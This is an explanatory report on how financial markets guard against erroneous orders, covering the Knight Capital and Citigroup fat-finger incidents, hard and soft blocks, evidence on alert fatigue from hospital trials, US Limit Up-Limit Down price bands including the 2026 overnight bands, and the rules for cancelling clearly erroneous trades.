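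In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. On 1 August, orders with the marker reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete. Staff trying to fix the problem then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there too.

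By the time Knight stopped the router, it held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and was short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule.

Knight's price check limited a parent order's price to no more than 9.5% above the best offer for a purchase, or no more than 9.5% below the best bid for a sale. But it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 customer orders behind the incident. Even if it had, it would have helped little in stocks whose prices moved by less than 9.5%.

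A working limit on total exposure would have stopped the router almost at once. The unwanted positions went to an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to any automatic control. Over the 45 minutes, the positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, enough to reach the limit in less than a second.

The limit would have had to count purchases and sales separately. Knight's positions totaled $6.65 billion, but only $350 million after subtracting one side from the other. A firm that nets its positions could miss most of the trades made by a malfunctioning program that buys some stocks and sells others. Netting makes sense for hedged positions, where gains on one offset losses on another, but Knight had not chosen these stocks as hedges.

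A message limit might also have worked if Knight had applied it to the router as a whole. The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, far too many for 212 small orders. But that was an average of only about ten a second in each of the 154 stocks involved, which might not stand out in a busy stock.

The most direct check would have compared the orders the router sent with the orders it received. If a customer wants 500 shares and the router has already sent child orders for 500, it should reject the next one. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such comparison. ESMA now expects firms to apply size limits to both parent and child orders, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that it cannot exceed the parent. FINRA recommends a similar check on price, in which a firm records the market price when it sends the first child order and compares later ones with that price to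 see whether its own orders are moving the price against it.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened that morning, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Unlike Goldman, Knight got little relief afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and let the trades in the other 148 stand. Many of Knight's trades were damaging because of their number, but their prices were too close to normal to qualify for cancellation. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, though in most cases by well under 30%.

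### What supervisors find now

More than a decade after these cases, FINRA still reports brokers that set unreasonable limits, cannot justify their limits, or run separate risk systems that nobody reviews together. Some let an exchange or trading venue set thresholds for them, which breaches the requirement for direct and exclusive control, and others do not understand how their vendors' checks work. FINRA's report selects problems from recent examinations and earlier reports and does not count the firms involved, so it is better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

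European supervisors jointly examined firms' pre-trade checks in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. ESMA says the supervisors found that most firms had built the checks into their trading and risk management, but that how firms set and governed them varied and was not always robust.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed a smaller group and found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, a more favourable conclusion (*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Many firms ran these controls on an internal server that an order had to pass before leaving the firm. The weaknesses were mainly in oversight. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff had a poor grasp of how the checks worked. The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, or formal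 assurances that they would make progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

All ten were principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and depend on algorithms. The FCA based its findings on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Such evidence can show that a firm has sensible checks, but not necessarily that they work in practice. Knight also had a $2 million limit on paper, and it did not stop the firm's erroneous orders.

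The FCA has since warned large banks more sharply. In March 2026 its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) told firms across the wholesale markets to review their trading controls and keep them effective. On 2 November it published new findings for wholesale banks, with algorithmic trading controls among the key areas (FCA, *Wholesale banks supervision*, 2026). According to Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026), the regulator had identified failures that left gaps in monitoring undetected and led banks to take trading positions they had not intended.

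## Warnings, hard blocks and Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trading software listed 711 warnings, and the trader clicked past them. Other controls stopped most of the orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

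The UK's FCA investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on that morning, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of problems with the firm's controls.

### A number in the wrong field

Citigroup had received a request that morning to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The firm would lose money on the trade if those shares fell, so the trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling European shares, starting with $58 million worth of them.

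The spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out the contents of such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader went directly to PTE, the desk's order management system, and chose a ready-made basket of European shares. PTE let traders enter the size as either a notional value in dollars or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large.

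PTE also showed the basket's value at a benchmark price, which the trader used to check the order. PTE normally calculated this value by multiplying the quantity by the index's closing level from the previous day. That morning the data feed for the closing level was down, so PTE used a default price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

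The default price of -1 made the check worthless, because multiplying by -1 only puts a minus sign in front of the quantity. The result would have matched any number the trader typed. Leaving the field blank or rejecting the order would have been safer.

### One window with 711 messages

At 08:56 PTE opened a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" that listed 711 messages, 65 reporting hard blocks and 646 reporting soft blocks. The window showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading every message would have meant going through 40 screenfuls. PTE did not require the trader to do this before choosing between two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the first without scrolling through the list.

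Most of the soft warnings were about single orders that exceeded $50 million or 30% of a stock's average daily volume. The basket had also exceeded a $100 million soft limit on its total value, but that warning was at the bottom of the list. Even there it gave no amount, because of the same gap in the data. It read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." (Wave notional is Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket.)

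PTE cancelled the orders that had triggered hard blocks and opened a second window, "Final Trade Confirmation". This one was short and correct, but the trader clicked "OK" even though it showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times the intended value.

The trader probably made this second click because they had already checked the size and seen the number they expected. The layout of the first window cannot explain it. A soft block relies on the judgment of the person who has just made the mistake, and someone who believes an order is right has little reason to study another request to confirm it.

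Citigroup had earlier signs that traders were ignoring the warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Three months later a trader on the same desk closed the same window and sent a basket of orders. The warning was accurate, because a software change had wrongly attached price limits to the orders, which then took unusually long to execute, though the loss was minor. The trader said the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the window's long list and one-click exit may have trained traders to dismiss it.

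### The missing limit

PTE applied several of the standard price and size checks, but London lacked the most important hard block. The table shows the limits the FCA lists for the desk's orders and the changes Citigroup made within two weeks.

| What the limit measures | Soft block | Hard block on 2 May 2022 | Hard block after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | None | $4 billion |
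| Value of one order | $50 million | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Number of shares in one order | None listed | 200 million | No change listed |
| One order as a share of average daily volume | 30% | None | 95% |

The $2 billion limit on a single order was far too high. The basket contained 349 stocks, so the trader's intended $58 million would have averaged about $166,000 an order. The limit allowed orders about 12,000 times that size.

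Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. The block was set at $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the erroneous basket's value, and would have cancelled every order in that basket. Citigroup did not add such a block to the London version of PTE until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident.

A hard limit based on average daily volume would also have stopped the whole basket. PTE had one, set at 95%, for orders that went directly to an exchange. It did not apply to the basket's orders because they went through Citigroup's own trading algorithms.

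### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The orders then moved to CitiSmart, the system that runs those algorithms. The table follows the basket from entry to sale.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
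| Accepted by CitiSmart | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader had chosen an algorithm that splits each order into small pieces and sells them over the day. This limited the damage, because only a small part of each order reached the market in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

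Four controls in CitiSmart suspended orders during the sale, mostly because the orders were generating messages too quickly. One of the four suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived. It stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had set the limit for this control at 5%, then raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years, long after the volatility had eased. The PRA found that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

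Citigroup's staff could also have stopped the sale sooner. Within six seconds of the orders' arrival, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. Anyone reading them could have seen that they all came from one trader. The team that normally watched the screen was away on scheduled leave, having handed over eight minutes before the alerts to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk did not escalate the alerts. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why.

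A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake by chance after opening a risk report at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report should have shown that Citigroup stood to gain from a rise in shares, with an exposure of $1.075 billion. Instead it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

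### Fines and repairs

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA treated the missing basket limit as the core of the case and calculated its fine from the revenue that desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block.

Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined a German subsidiary of the group a further €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Markets Media reported that the subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring of algorithmic trading to the London firm but remained responsible for it (*German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*, 2024).

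Citigroup lowered the hard limit on single orders three days after the incident and returned the price-move control to 5% the next day. A week later it added the hard blocks on basket value and daily volume. These repairs changed the limits but not the warning window.

Linklaters reads the two UK notices as showing that regulators now expect hard blocks on the value of a basket, the value of a single order, an order's share of average daily volume, and its distance from a target price. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, which meant it had never checked what would happen further along if a trader wrongly overrode a soft block.

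### Experiments on overridden warnings

Hospitals have studied this problem in more detail, because doctors order drugs and tests through software that warns them of possible mistakes. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. In earlier studies, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

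Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the rate at which clinicians accepted reminders. The rate also fell when a larger share of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that volume and repetition matter more than familiarity.

This was an observational study, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the pattern. Overriding an alert is also often the right decision. If nearly all the warnings people see are irrelevant, dismissing them saves time and is usually right until a serious one appears.

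How a warning asks for confirmation also matters. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, ran a randomised trial of ways to stop clinicians from placing orders for the wrong patient, an error much like typing a number into the wrong field. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A third group saw no check.

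The single click reduced the odds of an apparent error by 16% compared with no check, while typing the details reduced them by 40%. An apparent error meant that a clinician placed an order, quickly withdrew it and then placed it for another patient, so the measure misses errors that no one noticed. Phone calls to clinicians in an earlier phase had confirmed that about three-quarters of such events were real mistakes.

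A trading system could use the same idea by requiring the trader to type the intended value of a large basket and comparing it with the calculated value. On 2 May the trader would presumably have typed $58 million, and PTE would have calculated $444 billion. A click on "OK" gives the software no intended value to compare. But in the hospital trial, more than half of the apparent errors remained even with the typed check, which is too many when a single mistake can involve billions of dollars.

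Stronger blocks change behaviour more, but they can also cause harm. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial involving 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial tested a near-complete block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Clinicians could override the block by calling a pharmacist or by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn of the risk, which was the usual practice.

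The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of alerts in the group with the block and in 13.5% of equivalent cases in the other group. The success rate declined steadily after the first three months, though the block remained more effective than the phone call.

The hospital's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the block to half the clinicians. It later stopped the trial early because four patients had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin one and three days late. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the researchers could not say whether the block had done more good than harm.

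### Genuine orders that a block would stop

A hard block can stop a large order that someone really wants to place, which is the trading equivalent of a delayed treatment. This happened to Citigroup in May 2018, when a client was moving a large shareholding to the firm from another bank. To make the transfer, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The two orders should have cancelled each other out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

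Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase first and split it into two smaller orders. Only one, for 2 million shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. The staff did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale until it was too late to resend it. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

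The block worked as intended, but it stopped a transaction that would have been harmless as a whole, and staff had to rebuild it under a deadline. Citigroup later programmed CitiSmart to check each exchange's limits and keep orders within them. The client's holding was about one and a half times the stock's average daily volume, so the 95% hard limit that Citigroup added in 2022 would also have stopped both orders.

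Blocking only part of a trade carries a similar risk. On 2 May 2022 PTE removed the orders that broke its hard limits and passed the rest. If the basket had been genuine, Citigroup would have sold 291 stocks instead of 349 and been left with an unbalanced hedge. A block on the total value avoids this because it cancels the whole basket.

The need to let genuine orders through also determines how low a hard limit can go. The client's trade on 2 May gave Citigroup an exposure of more than $1 billion, so the desk might at times have had good reason to sell a basket of that size. A $4 billion limit allows such a sale but would miss many smaller mistakes. If the trader had used the right field and typed one extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million and would have triggered only the $100 million soft block. With two extra zeros, it would have been worth $5.8 billion, and the new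 hard block would have stopped it.

A hard block therefore suits orders so large that the desk would never want to place them. For orders that are larger than usual but below that level, a firm has to rely on warnings, which work best if they are few, show the total and make the trader enter a figure that the software can compare with the order. For the larger of these orders, the firm can use a block that only a second person can lift. Some hospital systems similarly let a user proceed only after an action such as consulting a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. A colleague who did not type the number is more likely to question it, though the delay can be costly shortly before a market closes.

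People also find ways around restrictions that get in the way of their work, as a Mizuho employee did in 2005 when he moved to a terminal with no order limit. Official safety guidance for US hospitals once recommended letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, and *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains why it no longer does. Later studies, including a randomised trial, found no fall in wrong-patient errors, and some clinicians reported using a colleague's log-in to open a second record. The trial was a weak test, however, because clinicians without the restriction also placed most of their orders with only one record open.

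Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum value limit in a system that quotes prices to clients. Each change needed approval from a risk committee, but the traders did not know this and never asked for approval.

Hard blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. At the same time, a software bug disabled the router's checks for duplicate orders, price and volume. Nobody noticed the fault until May, when the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange spotted the problem, and the router had generated more than a million orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it.

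## Reference prices and price bands

A price check compares a trade with a reference price, so a wrong reference price can make the check ineffective. This happened at Citigroup in 2022 with a default price of -1.

Markets usually base the reference price on the last sale, a recent average, the previous day's close or an estimate of the share's value.

### Four kinds of reference price

The last sale price is the quickest reference to look up. In a rule filing, FINRA (2022) kept it as the usual reference for reviewing trades after execution because calculating an average might take too long. It suits a stock that trades every few seconds, but it may be out of date for one that last traded three hours ago, and important news can make it outdated immediately. FINRA officers can therefore use another price in some of the cases they review, for example after relevant news, during extreme volatility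 or when an event affects 20 or more securities.

The last sale can itself also be a mistake. Suppose a stock trades nine times at $20 and then, because of a fat-finger error, once at $30. The next trade, at $20, is 33% below the last sale and looks like the error. But it is less than 5% below the average of the first ten trades, which is $21.

An average dilutes one bad price, but it lags behind a real move. If a stock falls steadily from $20 to $18 over five minutes, the average is about $19 and the latest price is 5.3% below it. A long run of bad trades also moves the average. Knight's router made about ten trades a second in each stock in 2012, or 3,000 in five minutes, so in some stocks a five-minute average would soon have consisted mostly of Knight's own trades.

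Trading during the day can't distort the previous day's close, but that close can be out of date. If a company reports terrible results in the evening and its shares rightly open 30% lower, every trade that morning looks like an error against it. A newly listed share, such as J-Com's in 2005, has no previous close.

When no recent price is a fair guide, someone has to work out a theoretical value from other facts. For a new share, FINRA starts with the offering price. After a stock split it applies the split ratio to the previous close, and after a spin-off or merger it uses the terms of the deal. When a share moves to an exchange from over-the-counter (OTC) trading, FINRA uses the last OTC close.

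Investors may honestly disagree with a theoretical value. Before Mizuho's order arrived, demand had pushed J-Com's indicative price 10.2% above its offer price, so a 10% limit around the offer price would have rejected genuine bids.

### When the reference is wrong

Errors at the opening are especially awkward because US price bands do not ordinarily apply to the opening auction on a share's main exchange, yet the price from that auction usually becomes the day's first reference price. FINRA's filing gives three examples of a bad opening price and one of a bad restart after a pause.

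The first example is a 1-for-10 reverse split, in which a company replaces every ten shares with one. A stock that closed at $5 should open near $50, but it opens at $5. The market's systems then correctly calculate bands 10% either side of $5, at $4.50 and $5.50. A trade at $5.40 passes because it is 8% above the reference price, although it is about 89% below the right price. An investor who had 1,000 old shares worth $5,000 now has 100 new ones, and would get $500 for them at $5 each.

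The bands also block trades at the right price, because $50 is 900% above the reference. If traders noticed the mistake and could raise the price by only 10% at a time, they would need 25 steps to get from $5 to $50.

In the second example, a company trading at $50 spins off a business that accounts for a fifth of its value. The parent should then trade at $40 and the new company at $10. The new shares open at $50 because buyers think they are the parent's, and the bands accept every trade near that price. The parent's previous close of $50 is also misleading, because it makes a correct trade at $40 look like a 20% error.

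In the third example, a single mistaken order is enough to make a stock that closed at $20 in OTC trading open on its new exchange at $0.20. Confusing dollars with cents would produce an error of this size.

In the fourth example, a bad price becomes the reference without anyone trading at it. A stock is trading at $20, with an upper band of $22. A buy order pushes the price to $22 and triggers a trading pause, and then the buyer cancels. There are no matching orders for a reopening auction, so trading resumes with the quotes left in the book, a bid at $10 and an offer at $90. The rules take the midpoint, $50, as the new reference and set bands at $45 and $55. FINRA would replace the $50 with $22, the upper band before the pause.

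The table measures a trade at the wrong reference price in each example.

| Example | Wrong reference | Distance from it | Corrected reference | Distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse split | $5 | 0% | $50 | 90% below |
| Spin-off | $50 | 0% | $10 | 400% above |
| Move from OTC trading | $0.20 | 0% | $20 | 99% below |
| Restart on wide quotes | $50 | 0% | $22 | 127% above |

Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% would not stop a trade at a wrong reference price, because the trade is 0% away from that price. Similarly, a limit on an AI agent's purchases would not stop a purchase at a wrong stored price if the limit were measured from that price.

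A check with reference price R and limit k accepts any price between R × (1 − k) and R × (1 + k). The right price, V, falls in that range only if R is between V ÷ (1 + k) and V ÷ (1 − k). With a 10% limit, the reference therefore has to be between 91% and 111% of the right price. If the reference is outside that range, the check rejects correct trades and accepts only wrong ones. In the reverse split, the reference is 10% of the right price, far below that range.

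If an officer finds that the reference price clearly deviated from the theoretical value, FINRA corrects it after the trades, applies the band percentage to the corrected price, and can cancel trades outside the resulting band. The filing had to state this exception explicitly because, under the rules adopted in 2022, trades inside the bands normally stand.

The remedy depends on someone noticing the error. In the reverse split, the trade prices are all consistent with one another, so the trading data alone may look normal, and the officer has to know about the split to recognize the error.

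### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The bands in FINRA's examples come from the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which the US exchanges and FINRA run jointly. They devised it after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the prices of individual shares swung violently within a short time. The plan began operating in 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. It covers listed shares and exchange-traded products (funds and similar investments that trade like shares) from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. It excludes options, rights and warrants.

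The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how reference prices are calculated. Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges, start with the opening price on the share's main exchange. If that exchange opens with quotes but no trade, they use its previous official closing price. If that exchange has not opened within five minutes and there have been no eligible trades, the price of the first eligible trade after 9:35 becomes the reference price.

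From then on, the reference is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The processors update it only if 30 seconds have passed and the new average is at least 1% away from the old reference, so smaller moves don't change the bands.

The width of the bands depends on the share's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000, plus exchange-traded products that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 contains the rest, including all leveraged products, which are designed to multiply the return on an index or other asset.

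| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Last 25 minutes of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% | Tier 1 doubles to 10%, Tier 2 stays at 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% | Both double |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | Both double |

Cheap shares get wider bands because a move of a few cents is a large percentage of their price. A share with a reference price of 50 cents can trade between 35 and 65 cents. The plan also used to double the bands at the opening, but a 2019 amendment ended this.

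The committee gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 and bands 5% either side, at $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose a trader wants 1,000 shares but types 100,000, with a limit price of $40. The order can buy only the shares offered at $26.25 or less. If the exchange leaves the rest of the order in the book at $26.25, the best bid in the country equals the upper band, and the stock enters a limit state. It also enters a limit state if the best offer equals the lower band.

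A limit state ends if sellers fill the bid or the bidder cancels it within 15 seconds. Otherwise the stock's main exchange must declare a five-minute trading pause. During the pause, traders can work out whether the price moved because of news or a mistake, and send new orders. Trading normally restarts with an auction.

Until the reference price changes, the bands keep the trader from overpaying by more than $1.25 a share. Without them, the trader could overpay by $15 a share if sellers were asking $40. The bands do not limit the number of shares, though. If sellers were offering 100,000 shares below $26.25, the whole erroneous order would execute without triggering a limit state.

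An order that keeps buying can also raise the bands. If the five-minute average reaches $25.20, it is 0.8% above the old reference price and the bands stay the same. At $25.40, it is 1.6% above, and the bands move to $24.13 and $26.67.

Wide quotes can produce a milder condition called a straddle state. In the $25 stock, this happens if the best bid is $23.50, below the lower band, while the best offer is $26, inside the bands. The main exchange can then choose whether to pause trading.

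### The plan's results in 2025

The bands came into play more often in 2025 than in 2024.

| Event | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +17.7% |

There was about one pause for every nine limit states, so most limit states ended within 15 seconds. The committee considers straddle states of little importance and attributes them largely to wide quotes early in the day.

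Trading in large companies' shares seldom paused. The roughly 1,000 company stocks in Tier 1 had about 0.4 pauses a day in total, while the roughly 4,400 Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more had about 31. Pauses were about five times as frequent per minute in the first 15 minutes of trading as in the middle of the day. This may be partly because quotes are wider then and the first reference price is based on a single opening price.

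The committee concluded that the bands did not need recalibrating, but its members represent the exchanges and FINRA, so it was judging its own plan. Volatility does not clearly explain the increase in pauses. Among Tier 2 company shares, which had most of the pauses, average volatility fell by 1% while the median rose by 11%. The report does not separate pauses caused by errors from those caused by news, so its figures are good evidence of how often the bands stop trading but cannot show how many mistakes the bands caught.

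### Fixed bands for overnight trading

A five-minute average needs steady trading, which is rare at night. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management analysis cited in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Until December 2026 this trading took place through brokerages and private venues. The main venues generally rejected orders more than 20% from a single fixed price.

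The exchanges adapted that method for their own overnight sessions, which were due to start on 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the new bands on 5 August, after nobody commented on the proposal. The bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time, on nights starting Sunday to Thursday.

Each stock has two reference prices, its official closing price that afternoon and the price of its last round-lot sale (a trade in the standard unit, usually 100 shares) as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and rises to $55 by 7:45, it can trade between $40 and $66 all night. For leveraged products, the exchange multiplies the 20% by the leverage, so a product that triples an index's return has bands of 60%.

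Each band must also be at least $1 from its reference price if the share closed below $1, and at least $3 away if it closed at $1 or more. The table shows the effect of this minimum when both reference prices are the same.

| Reference price | 20% of the price | Minimum distance | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10 | $3 | $40 | $60 |
| $10 | $2 | $3 | $7 | $13 |
| $2 | $0.40 | $3 | None in effect | $5 |
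| $0.50 | $0.10 | $1 | None in effect | $1.50 |

The exchanges explained in *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a proposal the SEC published, that they wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, which could block legitimate trading in low-priced shares.

The $3 minimum widens the bands for every ordinary share below $15, and it removes the protection against low prices for the cheapest shares. If the reference price is $2, subtracting $3 gives a negative lower band, which no sale price can breach. A trader who misplaced a decimal point could therefore sell that share for $0.20 at night, while during the day its bands would be $1.60 and $2.40.

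When a price reaches an overnight band, trading can continue inside the band without an automatic pause, but trading venues must have procedures to stop trades and displayed prices from going beyond it. The share's main exchange can halt trading if it thinks this is necessary for a fair and orderly market, and the share then stays closed for the rest of the session. The exchanges decided against overnight reopening auctions because they expected too few orders for an auction to work well. FINRA's example of a restart with quotes of $10 and $90 shows the risk of reopening without an auction.

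The exchanges must also adjust the two reference prices for events such as splits, though each exchange decides how to handle these events. Nasdaq generally keeps a stock halted until 8 a.m. on the day a split, spin-off or merger takes effect, according to the law firm Cooley's *24-Hour Trading*. The halt keeps cases like FINRA's reverse split and spin-off out of the overnight session. The markets close for only an hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., which Cooley notes may be too short to process some of the changes.

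### Whether fixed references go stale

Participants at an SEC roundtable in September 2026 warned that the restrictions could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

Suppose a stock is at $50 at the close and at 7:45 p.m., and news at 10 p.m. reduces its value to $30. The lower band stays at $40 until 4 a.m. Nobody can sell for less, and anyone who buys at $40 pays a third more than the stock is worth. The daytime bands would also block the fall at first, but a pause and an auction would normally follow within minutes and produce a new reference price.

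The exchanges had already conceded in their May proposal that the bands could interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading reveals a share's value, but they considered protection against erroneous trades in a thin market more important. They chose the second reference price because companies often release news after the close. This helps with results published at 4:30 p.m., but not with anything after 7:45, including events during the Asian trading day.

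They also set the bands to end at 4 a.m. so that prices could react freely to the news that many companies publish before the market opens. If orders keep arriving outside the bands before 4 a.m., the main exchange can halt the stock. In the example, a halt would prevent trades at $40, but it would also leave investors unable to sell until at least 4 a.m.

The exchanges' best evidence that the bands should rarely affect trading comes from Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue that rejects orders priced 20% or more away from its reference price. The data did not include rejected orders, so the exchanges counted securities that moved by 18% as likely to reach a 20% band. On an average day, they counted no S&P 500 stocks, 0.4 other stocks and 0.6 exchange-traded products, which together made up less than 0.1% of volume.

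Those figures are reassuring about an ordinary night, though the exchanges acknowledged that they could not see the rejected orders directly. An average is also a poor guide to a night when major news affects many stocks at once, which is when a stale reference price would do the most damage.

The exchanges expect to replace the fixed bands with sliding ones in 2027. These might, for example, rise if the best bid stays at the upper band for a long time. The exchanges may also set the percentages below 20% and vary them by tier.

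Sliding bands would let prices adjust to news, but an error could also move the bands. If a trader leaves an erroneous bid at the upper band without noticing, the system could treat it as lasting demand and raise the band. A fixed reference avoids this problem because no overnight order can change it.

The overnight sessions began on 6 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). The article closely follows the Associated Press's preview of the launch and does not cover the night's trading or whether any stock reached a band. The exchanges plan to report on the bands from the first full quarter of overnight trading, January to March 2027.

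## Cancelling trades by fixed percentages

When a bad trade gets past the pre-trade checks and the price bands, the market where it took place may still cancel it. US stock markets generally do so if the trade's price differs from the reference price, usually the last sale, by at least a fixed percentage called a numerical guideline.

FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* gives the guidelines for off-exchange trades in listed shares. Trades on an exchange fall under that exchange's own rules, such as Nasdaq's Rule 11890 or NYSE's Rule 7.10, which use the same percentages.

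Fixed thresholds are fairly recent. In 2005 NASD, FINRA's predecessor, proposed minimum price differences as a "bright line" for deciding which trades qualified for review (SEC, 2005). After the flash crash of 2010, new rules gave officials less freedom to depart from the thresholds.

### The current guidelines

| Reference price or event | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
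| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |
| Leveraged funds and notes | Not applicable | Daytime percentage × leverage |

The daytime column now matters only for the few trades that price bands do not cover, such as those in warrants.

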